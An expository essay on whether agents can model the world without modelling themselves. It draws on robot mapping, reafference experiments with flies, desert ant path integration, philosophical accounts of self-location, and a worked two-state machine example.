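# Can an agent model the world without modelling itself?

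## What it means to tell a self from a model of the world

In philosophy and AI research, an agent is anything that receives input from its surroundings and acts on them. Some agents have a world model, an internal state or structure from which they can predict, or correctly represent, what lies outside them. Some also have a self-model, which represents the agent's own body, states, dispositions or place in the world. A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple example with rudimentary forms of both, since it stores a map of the floor with a dot marking its own position. If an engineer deleted only the dot, what would the machine lose?

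If a robot vacuum cleaner's map is complete, removing the marker for the robot's own position leaves every wall in place. In *Saving the Baby*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael (2006) discusses a ship that steers by a map with a small model of the ship plotted on it. She defines a map as a representation of the landscape that is not relative to the ship's location. By that definition, what remains without the marker is still a map. But the vacuum cleaner can no longer use it to work out a route to its dock or tell which strip of carpet it has yet to clean. It has to fall back on the method of the early Roombas, which moved more or less at random and changed direction when their sensors met an obstacle or the top of a set of steps, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Roomba Now Sees and Maps a Home* (2015). A mapping robot can recover its position, however. TechRepublic's *Cracking Open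 the Roomba 980 robot vacuum* explains that the Roomba 980, which brought mapping to the range in 2015, uses its camera to pick out landmarks and finds its place on the map from them.

Deleting the dot while the robot is still drawing the map does more damage. A sensor registers an obstacle half a metre ahead, and the robot cannot enter the obstacle on the map unless it has some estimate of where it stood and which way it faced. *Towards Ubiquitous Mapping and Localization for Dynamic Indoor Environments* (2026) describes this as a circular dependency, since the robot needs its position to build the map and the map to find its position. Robots get round the circle by estimating both at once, a method with the name simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats it as a single problem in probability: given the control inputs u and the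 sensor measurements z up to time t, estimate the robot's state x and the map m together. In symbols, the robot computes p(x, m | z, u). The map alone then follows by summing over every state the robot might be in:

p(m | z, u) = ∫ p(x, m | z, u) dx

The finished map does not include the robot's position, though the robot used its position at every step to build the map. *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (2016) gives a contrasting example, in which a robot on a factory floor receives a map of artificial beacons. People drew up that map by hand, without using any estimate of the robot's position.

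So the answer about the dot depends on whether the question is about having, using or acquiring a world model. The larger question of whether an agent's models of the world and of itself are two things or one also needs to be split into narrower questions.

On one reading, telling a self-model from a world model means defining each without mentioning the other. Ma (2025), in *Embodiment without Body*, defines them by what they represent: world models represent the external environment, and self-models encode the agent's own states and boundaries.

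The question can also mean whether any system could have one model without the other. Definitions cannot settle this, since we can define the heart and the lungs separately, yet no human being lives with only one of them. Ma thinks the two models work together, with the self-model initiating an action, the world model predicting what the senses will register as a result, and the difference between the prediction and what they actually register correcting both.

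On the remaining reading, the question is whether a subject can experience a world without experiencing a self, or whether every experience includes an experience of a self. The evidence has to come from people, because there is little reason to think that the vacuum cleaner experiences anything. That evidence may support a different answer from the evidence about possession. A brain could keep separate structures for the body and the room and still produce experience in which the two are never separate. Equally, someone who reports that the self has vanished may still be using a model of the body, without noticing it, to guide a hand to a cup.

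### Two senses of "world model"

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and systems that jointly predict observations and actions. Zhu adds that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can count as implicitly containing a model of the world.

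"World model" has two senses that matter for the question about the self. In the predictive sense, a world model takes a state s and a candidate action a and returns the probability of each next state, p(s′ | s, a), or of what the sensors will register next. In the representational sense, it is an internal representation of how things are and need not forecast anything. The survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) divides the field this way. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) calls the two senses philosophically distinct and argues that, for models of the physical world, understanding should come first and prediction should serve it. That is advice for people who build robots, and it leaves open which sense the question about the self requires.

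Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define the representational sense precisely. A neural network turns sensor input into an intermediate state, and that state into an output. It contains a world model if some simple function, of a kind the researchers choose beforehand, can compute a simplified description of the world from the intermediate state. The network does not have to simulate the results of actions, and accurate predictions are not enough. A lookup table could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe, so someone who judged predictors only by their results would have to count it as a model of the game. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to call it one.

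The answer depends on which sense of "world model" is meant. A model that predicts what follows an action takes the agent's own action as an input. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the correct prediction of what happens when the wheels turn forward for one second depends on whether the robot is in the middle of the room or against a wall, and on the size of its wheels. It is hard to see how to remove the agent from such a model altogether, and the dispute is then over whether an action input represents the agent or is only a signal from the motors. Separation looks much easier if the model is an internal representation of how things are, because a floor plan can be complete and accurate without including the robot.

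The representational sense does not clearly favour separation, though. Li and colleagues illustrate their definition with a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner whose "world model" is the simplified state of the robot within a floor plan. On that usage, deleting the dot that marks the robot deletes the world model. Li and colleagues are not writing about selves, and for their purposes the robot's body is another object in the room. But their example shows that two people can agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree on whether the dot belongs to its model of the world. One remedy is to say each time what the model is a model of. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) do this in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, where they define separate models for an environment, an agent and the two coupled together.

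### How far the self is involved

"Modelling itself" is just as loose, and much of the disagreement about selves and world models comes from running together three grades of involvement.

The weakest is built-in dependence, where the agent's processing works only because of some fact about the agent that nothing in the agent represents. For example, the early Roomba's bump-and-turn routine works because its sensors face the way it travels. A robot could also record its surroundings this way, listing a wall half a metre ahead and a chair leg to the left. All the distances in the record are measured from the robot, but the record doesn't represent the robot itself.

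The middle grade is self-representation, where a variable in the agent tracks one of the agent's own states and can be right or wrong about it. The dot on the map is an example. The Roomba 980 updates its estimate of its position using a floor-tracking sensor and a count of its wheel turns, and such estimates do go wrong. According to *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping*, a position computed from a robot's wheels alone drifts so quickly that it becomes unusable after a few metres. Roboticists also study a more drastic error called the kidnapped robot problem, in which somebody picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere, but it still estimates with high confidence that it is in the old place.

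An engineer can move a fact from one grade to the other. Suppose a robot's software converts wheel turns into distance by assuming that the wheels keep their original size. As the wheels wear down, the distances become wrong, and nothing in the robot tracks the change. But a designer can have the robot estimate such quantities too, and *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* mentions sensor biases and calibration parameters among the candidates. Zhu makes the same change in a theoretical framework, which at first assumes a fixed body, with fixed sensors and a fixed set of possible actions, and has no symbol for it. In a remark, Zhu then explains how to add a variable b for the body and condition the dynamics and the policy on it, so that one framework can cover many robots.

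The strongest grade is self-identification, in which the agent represents something as being itself, as people do with the word "I". It is not obvious whether the vacuum cleaner does this. If two of them share one map with a dot for each, each can steer by its own dot because its wiring connects its motors to that dot and not to the other. Nothing on the map distinguishes "the robot by the sofa" from "me, by the sofa". By this test, the machine has self-representation, supported by built-in dependence, but not self-identification.

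Ismael would probably grant the vacuum cleaner more. She describes the ship's position fixes as having the content of self-locating beliefs, even though the ship's crew are automatons with no grasp of where they are. She bases this on the marker's role in the choice of a course, which in turn moves the ship. The two verdicts differ over how much the words "as being itself" require, and watching the vacuum cleaner for longer would not settle that.

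### The positions in dispute

The separation claim is that an agent can understand an external world without modelling itself. The agent may still be built to rely on facts about itself, because relying on a fact does not require modelling it. The claim does not imply that agents commonly work without a self-model, or that they should.

According to the representational view of perception, perceiving consists in or depends on internal states that represent the world and can misrepresent it. Its main rival is naive realism, the view that an ordinary perceptual experience is made up of the external object itself rather than an inner representation of it.

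According to the fabricated-model objection, everything people experience, including the self, is a model made in the mind. If so, nobody encounters an external world from which they could distinguish a self. The objection draws on the idea of a transparent model, which its user does not experience as a model, so its content seems simply to be there. Ma summarises the best-known use of this idea, by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that the self people experience is the content of a transparent self-model.

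The representational view is compatible with the separation claim but does not imply it. An internal state can represent a coin on the table without representing anything about the person looking at it, much as a floor plan can leave out the robot. But someone could accept that perception works by representation and still insist that every perceptual representation includes the perceiver's position or point of view.

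The fabricated-model objection combines the representational view that perceivers have inner models with the further claim that these models are all anyone ever experiences. It is meant to undercut the separation claim by removing the external world that the agent was supposed to understand. The objection applies most directly to the reading about experience. Applying it to the other two readings requires a further step, from the premise that the mind makes both models to the conclusion that neither is about anything outside the mind. The vacuum cleaner's software makes both the map and the dot, yet people ordinarily take the map to be of the floor. Much of the debate between the objection's supporters and critics is about whether human experience allows a similar reply.

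A related idea comes from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. iCog's *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing* describes a version in which the mind is secluded from its environment, including the body, and can know it only by inference. This is weaker than the objection, because a mind that has to infer the world may still infer it correctly. But the theory also gives a different reason to doubt the separation claim. A predictive brain has to model the causes of its input, and the agent is one of those causes whenever it moves, so iCog concludes that the brain needs a self-model.

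### What would count as evidence

The separation claim is only that an agent can model the world without modelling itself, so one clear case would establish it. A floor plan in a drawer represents the floor without modelling itself, but it doesn't count because it receives no input and does nothing, so it isn't an agent.

The tests that Li and colleagues propose for world models can also be used for self-models. Researchers look for a simple function that computes the relevant fact from the system's internal state. They check that the same kind of function could not compute it directly from the input, which would mean that the system's processing had contributed nothing, and that the task does not simply require the fact as output. Then they alter the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. For the vacuum cleaner, they would run these tests once for the walls and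 once for the robot's own position.

Showing that a self-model is absent is harder than showing that one is present. Even if no simple function recovers the robot's position, a complicated one might, and whether that counts depends on how much complexity the definition allows. The answer also depends on which grades of self-model count. If built-in dependence is enough, every agent has a self-model, and no experiment could support the claim that an agent can model the world without modelling itself.

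The reverse case, a self-model without a world model, would bear on whether the two are one thing, though not directly on the separation claim. If world models occurred without self-models but never the reverse, an agent might be able to gain a self-model only by adding it to a world model it already has. Robotics offers some candidates for the reverse case. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020) notes that an industrial arm leaves the factory with a fixed model of its own body in the controller. The arm need not model the objects around it. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) built a robot that learns a self-model which predicts, from the robot's current state, whether its body occupies a given point in space. The self-model was accurate to about one percent of the workspace.

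A more ambitious candidate separates self from world less cleanly. In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) let simulated robots move at random and trained a model on the recorded positions and speeds of the joints and the body's velocity, roll and pitch. Given any such state and a motor command, the model predicted the next state. The team then trained controllers on the model's predictions instead of in the simulator, and a four-legged robot learned first to walk and then, with no new data on its movements, to jump. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe this as separating a model of the self from a model of everything else. But how fast a body moves after its legs push off depends on the floor and on gravity, so a model that predicts this well has learned something about both. According to *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, the "self-model" of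 an earlier four-legged robot was a physics simulator that explicitly represented the robot's environment as well as its limbs, motors and sensors.

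## A fly with its head turned round and an ant on stilts

The simulated robots that Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained learned about their bodies and the floor from a single stream of data. Animals' senses also mix information about their own bodies with information about their surroundings. If the image on a fly's eyes slides to the right, the surroundings may have moved right, or the fly may have turned left. In *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, the biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt (1950) asked how a nervous system copes with this. Their guiding question, quoted by Hoffmann (2018) in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*, was what happens to the input that a movement causes. This reversed the usual question in the study of reflexes, which was what movement a given input causes. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt called input caused by the animal's own movement reafference, and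 input from any other source exafference.

### The fly in the striped drum

Their test animal was the hoverfly *Eristalis*, which walked about inside a cylinder with vertical black and white stripes. According to Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, whenever the cylinder rotated, the fly followed it very closely. Fischer (2024), in a Bonn dissertation on fruit flies, explains that this optomotor response normally helps a fly keep a straight course. A fly that strays sees the scenery rotate, and by turning with the scenery it straightens its path.

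Puzzlingly, the fly also turned by itself without difficulty when the cylinder stood still. When a fly turns left, the stripes sweep rightwards across its eyes, just as they would if the cylinder had rotated to the right, so the optomotor response ought to turn the fly back again. Heisenberg and Wolf (1988) restate the point in *Reafferent control of optomotor yaw torque in Drosophila melanogaster*. If a fly could not tell the two kinds of motion apart, its own reflex would immobilise it.

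The fly may suppress the reflex while it turns, making it in effect blind to the stripes. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt thought instead that the reflex stays on, and that the nervous system compares the incoming motion with the motion that the turn should produce. To test the two explanations, they twisted the fly's head 180 degrees, so that it was upside down. The left eye was now on the right, and stripes that moved right registered as moving left.

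Both hypotheses predict that such a fly, standing still, will turn the wrong way when the cylinder rotates. Their predictions differ when the cylinder is still and the fly starts to turn. If the fly ignores what it sees during a turn, it should turn normally despite the position of its head. If it compares what it sees with what it expects, the comparison should go wrong. The fly kept circling without stopping, so it had not been ignoring what it saw during its turns.

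The principle is a subtraction. Let s be the image motion that reaches the eyes and ŝ the motion that the animal's own movement should produce. The nervous system responds to the remainder:

r = s − ŝ

Motion to the right is positive in this example. When a normal fly turns left at 30 degrees per second in a stationary drum, it sees the stripes move right at 30, so s is 30. The predicted motion is also 30, so the remainder r is 0 and the reflex doesn't respond. If the drum rotates right at 10 during the same turn, s is 40 and r is 10, the drum's actual speed. If the fly's head is upside down, the same left turn in a stationary drum gives s = −30, while the prediction is still 30, so r = −30 − 30 = −60. The fly responds as if the drum were rotating left at 60 degrees per second and speeds up its left turn to follow it, which makes the remainder even larger.

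Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the prediction comes from an efference copy, a duplicate of the command sent to the muscles. Hoffmann points out that the prediction cannot be a strict duplicate of the command. A command to move the eyes specifies contractions in at least three pairs of muscles, whereas the resulting input is a pattern of signals across the retina, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Something has to translate the command into the input it is likely to cause.

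Hoffmann also describes evidence for such a prediction in people. The physician Kornmüller paralysed people's eye muscles with curare and asked them to look to the right. Their eyes did not move, but they reported that the whole scene jumped to the right. The subtraction gives the same result. A gaze shift of 10 degrees to the right should move the image 10 degrees to the left, so ŝ is −10. The image on the retina did not move, so s is 0 and the remainder is +10, a movement to the right. The apparent jump must therefore have come from the attempt to look.

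### Whether the fly needs a copy

The fly experiment supports less than this. Heisenberg and Wolf note that Mittelstaedt himself pointed out in 1951 that the behaviour of *Eristalis* required no efference copy. The fly might simply add an internally generated urge to turn to a reflex that is always on. Suppose that without vision the fly would turn left at a rate c, that it actually turns at a rate w, and that the reflex opposes image motion with strength g. Then

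w = c − gw, so w = c / (1 + g)

With c = 60 and g = 1, the fly turns at 30 degrees per second. The reflex slows the turn without preventing it, and the fly predicts nothing. With the head upside down, the reflex adds to the turn, so w = c + gw. If g is 1 or more, the turn grows until the muscles reach their limit. This simpler fly would also have circled endlessly, so the experiment counts against suppression but doesn't show that the fly subtracts a prediction.

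Powers (2010), in *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*, makes a similar objection from engineering. In von Holst's diagram, the command goes to the muscles, a copy of it meets the returning input, and the difference travels up to higher centres. Powers thinks von Holst came close to inventing control theory but sent the difference to the wrong place. In a feedback controller, the command is a reference signal that specifies what input the system should be getting. The difference between this and the actual input is the error, which drives the muscles. The command itself goes only to the point of comparison, so it isn't a copy of another command sent to the muscles.

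Unlike either of these simpler designs, a fly with a prediction would respond differently to the same image motion depending on whether it had caused that motion. Heisenberg and Wolf looked for this difference in the fruit fly *Drosophila*. In 1979 they glued flies to a meter that recorded how hard each fly tried to turn, and a motor rotated the surrounding panorama accordingly. The flies often turned in bursts of about half a second. During a burst they did not respond to the image motion that the turn caused, but they responded quickly and vigorously if the experimenters moved the panorama the opposite way.

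In their 1988 experiments, Heisenberg and Wolf made the comparison more directly. They recorded the motion of the panorama while a fly controlled it against a slow artificial drift, then replayed the same motion to the same fly with the control disconnected. The average response was weaker during the replay, by 50 percent in one set-up and 65 percent in another. A simple feedback loop with random turning added should have responded almost equally in both conditions. The flies took less than a tenth of a second to distinguish motion they had caused from motion they had not.

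Recordings from single neurons support the same conclusion. Large cells in the fly's third visual centre respond to the image motion produced when the fly flies forward or turns. In fruit flies, motion from front to back excites some of these cells and motion from back to front inhibits them. *Cellular evidence for efference copy in Drosophila visuomotor processing* (Kim, Fitzgerald and Maimon, 2015) reports recordings from motion-sensitive cells of this type in tethered flying fruit flies. During rapid turns, the cells received an additional input related to the movement, with the right sign and timing to suppress their response to the turn.

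The fruit fly's behaviour probably doesn't always follow the subtraction exactly, though. In the 1988 experiments, a displacement of a tenth of a degree against the expected direction produced a fast response, but displacements in the expected direction had no comparable effect. If the subtraction were exact, too much motion in the expected direction should also leave a remainder. The fly may be making a cruder prediction, mainly of which way the image will move. Other flies may not predict at all. Heisenberg and Wolf report that comparable experiments on the housefly had shown no sign that it treats self-caused motion differently.

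### The ant's walk home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* have a harder problem, because they have to find a nest they can't see. They search for food on winding paths that can take them as far as 1,200 metres, according to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, and then return directly across open ground. They do this by path integration, adding up the direction and length of each part of the journey. The running total is the home vector, which *Walking on inclines* defines as the nest's direction and distance from the animal's current position.

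If stride i has length ℓᵢ and direction uᵢ, the home vector after n strides is

h = −(ℓ₁u₁ + ℓ₂u₂ + … + ℓₙuₙ)

An ant that takes 300 one-centimetre strides east from its nest and then 400 north is 5 metres from the nest. If its nervous system overestimates every stride by 10 percent, it will calculate a distance of 5.5 metres but still get the direction right. The ants get direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. It was unclear how they measured distance until Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, changed the length of the ants' legs to test whether they use their strides.

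Wittlinger and colleagues trained ants in Tunisia to walk 10 metres along a narrow channel from the nest to a feeder. They caught the ants at the feeder and either glued pig bristles to their legs as stilts or cut the legs short. They then fed each ant and put it in a parallel channel that was long enough for it to run more than 10 metres. An ant in this channel runs homewards until it reaches the place where it expects the nest, then makes a U-turn and searches back and forth. The centre of that search shows how far away the ant took the nest to be.

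The researchers returned the ants to the nest and tested them again on a later trip, when they had walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. The results for groups of 25 ants are below, along with the change in stride length that the team later measured from high-speed film.

| Legs | Change in stride length | Search centre, legs altered at the feeder | Search centre, legs altered before the walk out |
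|---|---|---|---|
| Stilts | +31.5% | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | none | 10.20 m | not applicable |
| Feet removed | −15.1% | 6.95 m | 9.55 m |
| Legs cut at mid-tibia | −27.7% | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Suppose an ant walks out a distance D in strides of length ℓ, which takes D/ℓ strides. If it then walks home in strides of length ℓ′ and stops after the same number, it covers

D × ℓ′/ℓ

If D is 10 metres and strides are 31.5 percent longer, the ant walks 13.15 metres. It passes the nest because the distance it registers for each stride is now too short. If the legs changed before the outward walk, ℓ and ℓ′ are equal and the ratio is 1. An ant gets home if its stride length is the same in both directions, even if its nervous system registers the wrong length. The ants could therefore do well in the second test without noticing that their legs had changed.

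The film also showed that all three altered groups missed the nest by more than their strides would explain, by about 17 percent of the homing distance on average. A second measure of distance might account for this. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes an odometer based on optic flow, the movement of the ground's image across the lower part of the eye. An ant on stilts is further from the ground, so the image moves more slowly and the ant should walk too far. But the researchers had made the channel nearly featureless, and earlier work had estimated that optic flow contributed less than 10 percent, so they left the question open.

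Other explanations fit the main result less well. If ants measured the time they had been walking, the ants on stilts should have fallen short, since they often walked more slowly than normal ants. If they measured effort, carrying a load should make them misjudge the distance, but it does not.

Normal ants take longer strides when they walk faster, and they allow for this when judging distance, so they aren't merely counting steps. Steck, Wittlinger and Wolf (2009), in *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis, remains unaffected*, had ants walk over corrugated ground that changed their pattern of footfalls. The ants still judged the distance correctly, and Steck and colleagues suggest that sense organs in the legs supply the length of each stride. If these organs register the movement of the joints, stilts would mislead them, because the same movement now carries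 the ant further.

### Which grade of self-involvement each animal shows

Both animals show built-in dependence. The fly's visual reflex works only if its head is the right way up, and the circling suggests that nothing in *Eristalis* tracked the head's orientation. The ant's distance estimate depends on how far its legs carry it for a given movement of the joints, so an ant on new stilts misjudges distance for the same reason as the robot with worn wheels.

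It is unclear whether *Eristalis* also represents itself, because Mittelstaedt's simpler design has no variable that tracks the fly's own state. The case for *Drosophila* is stronger, because it has a signal that varies with the direction of the fly's own turn and changes how the fly treats the resulting image. That signal tracks at least something about the fly. It can also be wrong, for example when the fly is glued in place and an experimenter controls the panorama.

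The fruit fly may be able to correct some of its errors. *Dissecting fly course control* (Brembs, 2013) describes an experiment in which the panorama rotates in the same direction as a tethered fly's attempted turns, as if the fly were wearing inverting goggles. At first the fly faces the same runaway turning as *Eristalis*, but it learns to compensate. This suggests the relation between a command and its visual effect, which looked fixed by the fly's construction, is partly adjustable. It doesn't show that the fly represents the relation, because learning could simply weaken or reverse the reflex.

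The ant is a clearer case than the fly. When the nest is out of sight, the ant can't correct its course by visual reflex, so it needs a stored quantity that changes as it walks. The stilts experiment shows that this quantity can be wrong, and by how much. It is less clear whether the quantity represents the nest's position or the ant's own. "The nest is 10 metres north of here" and "I am 10 metres south of the nest" require the same two numbers, direction and distance, and the ant would walk the same way in either case.

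Neither experiment gives any reason to think the animals identify themselves. The fly's motor commands reach only its own muscles, and the ant's leg organs respond only to its own legs, so neither animal has to work out which fly or ant it is.

### Modelling oneself as a cause

The philosophers Jakob Hohwy and John Michael would say that the animals need more than built-in dependence. They argue from predictive processing that a brain has to model the agent as one of the causes of its input. As iCog presents their view, the brain models the agent the same way it models any other cause. This model includes the agent's body and path through the world, as well as hidden causes such as character traits, biases, desires and intentions.

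The two experiments support part of this. An ant that misjudges its own stride misjudges where the nest is, and a fly whose vision no longer fits its movements chases a drum that is standing still. An animal that moves can't get the world right without correcting for its own movements. But it doesn't follow that the animal has to model itself, because there are other ways to make that correction. Mittelstaedt's simpler fly turns successfully without predicting the effects of its movements. Hohwy and Michael could reply that this fly doesn't have a predictive brain, so their premise doesn't apply to it. That is fair, but it limits a claim about all agents to those with predictive brains.

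An animal that predicts the effects of its own actions may still be far from having a model of itself. Liesner and Kunde (2021), in *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self*, argue that control over sensory input is not enough to distinguish a self. Moving the eyes shifts everything on the retina, so if control were enough, everything a person can see would be part of that person. They think an agent also needs signals that only its own body can produce, such as touch and the sense of limb position. By this standard, the fruit fly's prediction only separates one part of the image motion from another, without specifying what sort of thing caused either. The ant's leg organs do provide bodily signals of this kind, but Liesner and Kunde treat these as necessary for a self and do not claim they are sufficient.

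In "Thought without Representation" (1986), the philosopher John Perry gives a more general reason to doubt the step. He imagines a people, the Z-landers, who never travel or hear about the weather elsewhere. When one of them says "It is raining", the remark is true only if it is raining in Z-land, and the others close their windows there. But no word in the sentence stands for Z-land, and nothing in their thoughts has to either. Z-land's weather is the only weather they encounter or act on, so their thoughts about rain concern the right place without representing it. If they began to hear about rain in other countries, they would need to represent which place each report was about.

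An ant's home vector is correct or incorrect only relative to that ant. The vector need not represent the ant, though, because it never guides any other ant.

François Recanati accounts for the missing element by distinguishing a state's content from its mode. The content is what the state represents, and the mode is the kind of state it is, such as seeing, remembering or feeling one's limbs move. In the account that iCog quotes, the same content can be true for one person and false for another, and the mode determines which person it is assessed for. In the ant's case, the content would be "nest 10 metres to the north", and because the vector comes from the ant's own walking, the distance and direction would be measured from the ant.

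iCog uses the distinction against Hohwy and Michael, with the example of someone reaching for a mug in front of a mirror. Going by the reflection, that person could mistake their own arm for someone else's. Going by the feeling of the arm moving, they could not, because nobody feels another person's arm move in that way. If the self were one more cause that the brain infers, iCog argues, it would be hard to explain why this mistake is possible in one case and not in the other. The ant on stilts shows the same contrast. It is wrong by about five metres about how far it has to walk, but its leg organs leave no room for a mistake about whose steps they are registering.

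The disagreement is smaller once we separate the animal's identity from its changing states. Which ant is walking never varies from that ant's point of view, so Perry's treatment fits, and the ant doesn't need to represent its identity. Its stride length does vary with speed and terrain, and the ant could not get home unless something inside it varied accordingly. Hohwy and Michael are right about the ant in this respect, and probably about the fruit fly, but only about a few changing quantities. Traits, biases and intentions play no part in explaining either experiment.

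Perry's later work may give the ant a self-notion after all. Wotton (2024), in *The Philosopher and the Beetle*, describes Perry's self-notion as a mental representation that contains only information gained in ways that normally tell an agent about itself. That information guides actions that normally affect the same agent. The ant's record of its strides appears to meet both conditions, if it counts as a mental representation. Wotton adds that an agent at first holds such information only implicitly, in representations that are explicitly about its surroundings. Perry's earlier essay suggests something similar about the home vector.

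Wotton then argues that predictive processing has a stronger consequence. On its standard theory, attention means giving more weight to reliable prediction errors than to unreliable ones. An agent with a fallible self-model will make prediction errors about itself and has to weigh those too. It explicitly represents whatever it attends to in this way, so even a beetle with attention could explicitly represent itself as an agent. Wotton thinks this is so surprising that we must either accept it or give up something else, perhaps the theory of attention, Perry's theory, or the idea that predictive processing applies to every organism. The ant has two odometers whose readings it might weigh against each other, but *Two distance memories in desert ants* says that how they interact is still an enigma.

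Whether the home vector counts as a world model matters a good deal for the separation claim. The vector correctly represents where something outside the ant is, which is enough for the representational sense of the term. If Perry's early treatment is right, the ant has a small model of the world that leaves out the ant itself, though it could only have built that model by keeping track of its own legs.

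## A two-state machine: separate models of world, agent and both together

Nobody can yet write down everything that an ant's nervous system keeps track of, so it is hard to be sure what the ant's home vector leaves out. A small enough machine can be described completely. Baltieri and colleagues define separate models for an environment, an agent and the two together. They work through a machine whose world contains a single hidden bit, where they can count exactly how many states each model needs.

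An observer could build all three models from the same list of the agent's actions and the observations that followed them. The models differ in what the observer wants to predict.

### Sorting the past by what it predicts

Most of a long record makes no difference to what happens next. If two records lead to exactly the same predictions, a model can treat them as one. Baltieri and colleagues group such records together and define each group as a state of the model, which gives the fewest states that keep the predictions exact.

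Let h and h′ be two records, A a sequence of future actions and O a sequence of future observations. The environment model puts h and h′ in the same group if

P(O | A, h) = P(O | A, h′)

for every sequence of actions, including those the agent would never choose. The agent model exchanges the two roles and groups the records if

P(A | O, h) = P(A | O, h′)

for every sequence of observations, so it describes how the agent would respond to anything that might happen to it. The joint model takes no input. It groups the records if

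P(A, O | h) = P(A, O | h′)

which means that the agent and its environment, left to run together, will carry on in the same way.

For a robot vacuum cleaner, an engineer would use the environment model to predict what the bumper will register if the robot drives forward, and the agent model to predict what the robot will do if the bumper registers a wall. The joint model predicts how an afternoon's cleaning will go.

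### One hidden bit

In the example, the environment is a single bit. The agent can "reset" the bit, which replaces it with the result of a fair coin toss, or "hold" it, which leaves it unchanged. After each action the agent gets a reading of the bit, and the reading is wrong with probability 0.1.

Just after a reset, before the reading, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each reading of 1 multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each reading of 0 divides them by 9. If k of the n readings since the last reset were 1, the odds are

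9^(2k − n)

One reading of 1 gives odds of 9 and a belief of 9/10, or 0.9. If the agent holds and reads 1 again, the odds are 81 and the belief is 81/82, about 0.988. If it holds and reads 1 a third time, the belief is 729/730, about 0.9986.

Each of these beliefs leads to a different prediction. If the bit is 1 with probability p and the agent holds once more, the next reading will be 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. This is 0.82 after one reading of 1, 0.890 after two and 0.899 after three. It keeps rising towards 0.9 without reaching it, so every further reading of 1 produces a new prediction and therefore a new state. The differences soon become tiny, but they matter later, because it takes three readings of 0 to cancel three readings of 1 and only two to cancel two. Since the environment model has to cover every sequence of actions, including a thousand holds in a row, it needs infinitely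 many states.

### Adding the controller

Baltieri and colleagues then connect the bit to a simple controller with three modes. In the first, the controller resets the bit and moves to the second mode, whatever the reading. In the second, it holds. If the reading is then 1, it enters the third mode and holds once more before returning to the first. If the reading is 0, it returns directly to the first.

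The agent model needs three states, one for each mode. The reset mode differs from the others in its next action. The two hold modes start with the same action, but after a reading of 1, the controller holds again from one and resets from the other.

Four short records show how differently the models sort the past.

| Record, starting with a reset | Belief that the bit is 1 | Controller's next step |
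|---|---|---|
| Read 1 | 0.9 | First hold |
| Read 0 | 0.1 | First hold |
| Read 1, hold, read 1, hold, read 0 | 0.9 | Reset |
| Read 1, hold, read 0 | 0.5 | Reset |

The environment model groups the first record with the third, because the belief is 0.9 in both and nothing else affects future readings. The agent model separates those two, because the controller will hold after the first and reset after the third. It groups the first record with the second, and the third with the fourth. The joint model groups only the third and fourth, because a reset is about to make the old belief irrelevant in both.

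The joint model has five states in all:

| Controller's next step | Readings since the reset | Belief that the bit is 1 | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Any | Irrelevant | 0.50 |
| First hold | 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| First hold | 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Second hold | 1, 1 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| Second hold | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

There are so few states because the controller never holds more than twice in a row, so the long runs of readings that gave the environment model infinitely many states never happen.

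### A world model limited to what the agent does

An observer who only watched this controller would not need most of the full environment model. Baltieri and colleagues therefore define a restricted version that covers only the actions the agent takes. A query about any other action, such as holding when the controller is about to reset, returns a failure symbol and puts the model in a failure state that it never leaves. For this machine, the restricted model has six states, the five from the joint model plus the failure state.

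The link to the joint model is general. Baltieri and colleagues prove that two records in the same joint state always belong to the same state of the restricted environment model, which can therefore have at most one state more than the joint model. Its predictions come from the joint model too. The probability of observation o after action a is

P(o | a) = P(a, o) / P(a)

where both probabilities on the right are those of the joint model in its current state. No such simple rule connects the unrestricted models. Multiplying the environment's states by the agent's gives an upper limit on the number of joint states only under extra assumptions, and here that limit would be infinite.

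The restricted model contains information about the agent, even though it takes actions and returns observations as a model of the world would. In this machine, queries succeed for only one action in each ordinary state, so anyone with the restricted model could recover the controller's entire plan by noting which queries failed. If the controller sometimes acted at random, dividing by P(a) would remove information about how often it chose each action, but the failed queries would still show which actions it never took.

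This matters for the separation claim because agents often learn about the world from their own behaviour. A model learned that way may include the agent's habits even if no part of it is labelled as describing them. Baltieri and colleagues likewise warn researchers who study trained AI systems that a compact internal representation may describe how the system and its environment behave together, and fail for actions that the system doesn't take.

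An ideal observer would need these models, but the controller doesn't have to contain any of them, and its memory holds much less. It ignores the reading after a reset, so in its first hold mode it has no information about the bit. It has information only in its second hold mode, where the last reading was 1, so the bit is 1 with probability 0.9. The controller can work with almost no world model because it has no goal.

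### Whether competence requires a world model

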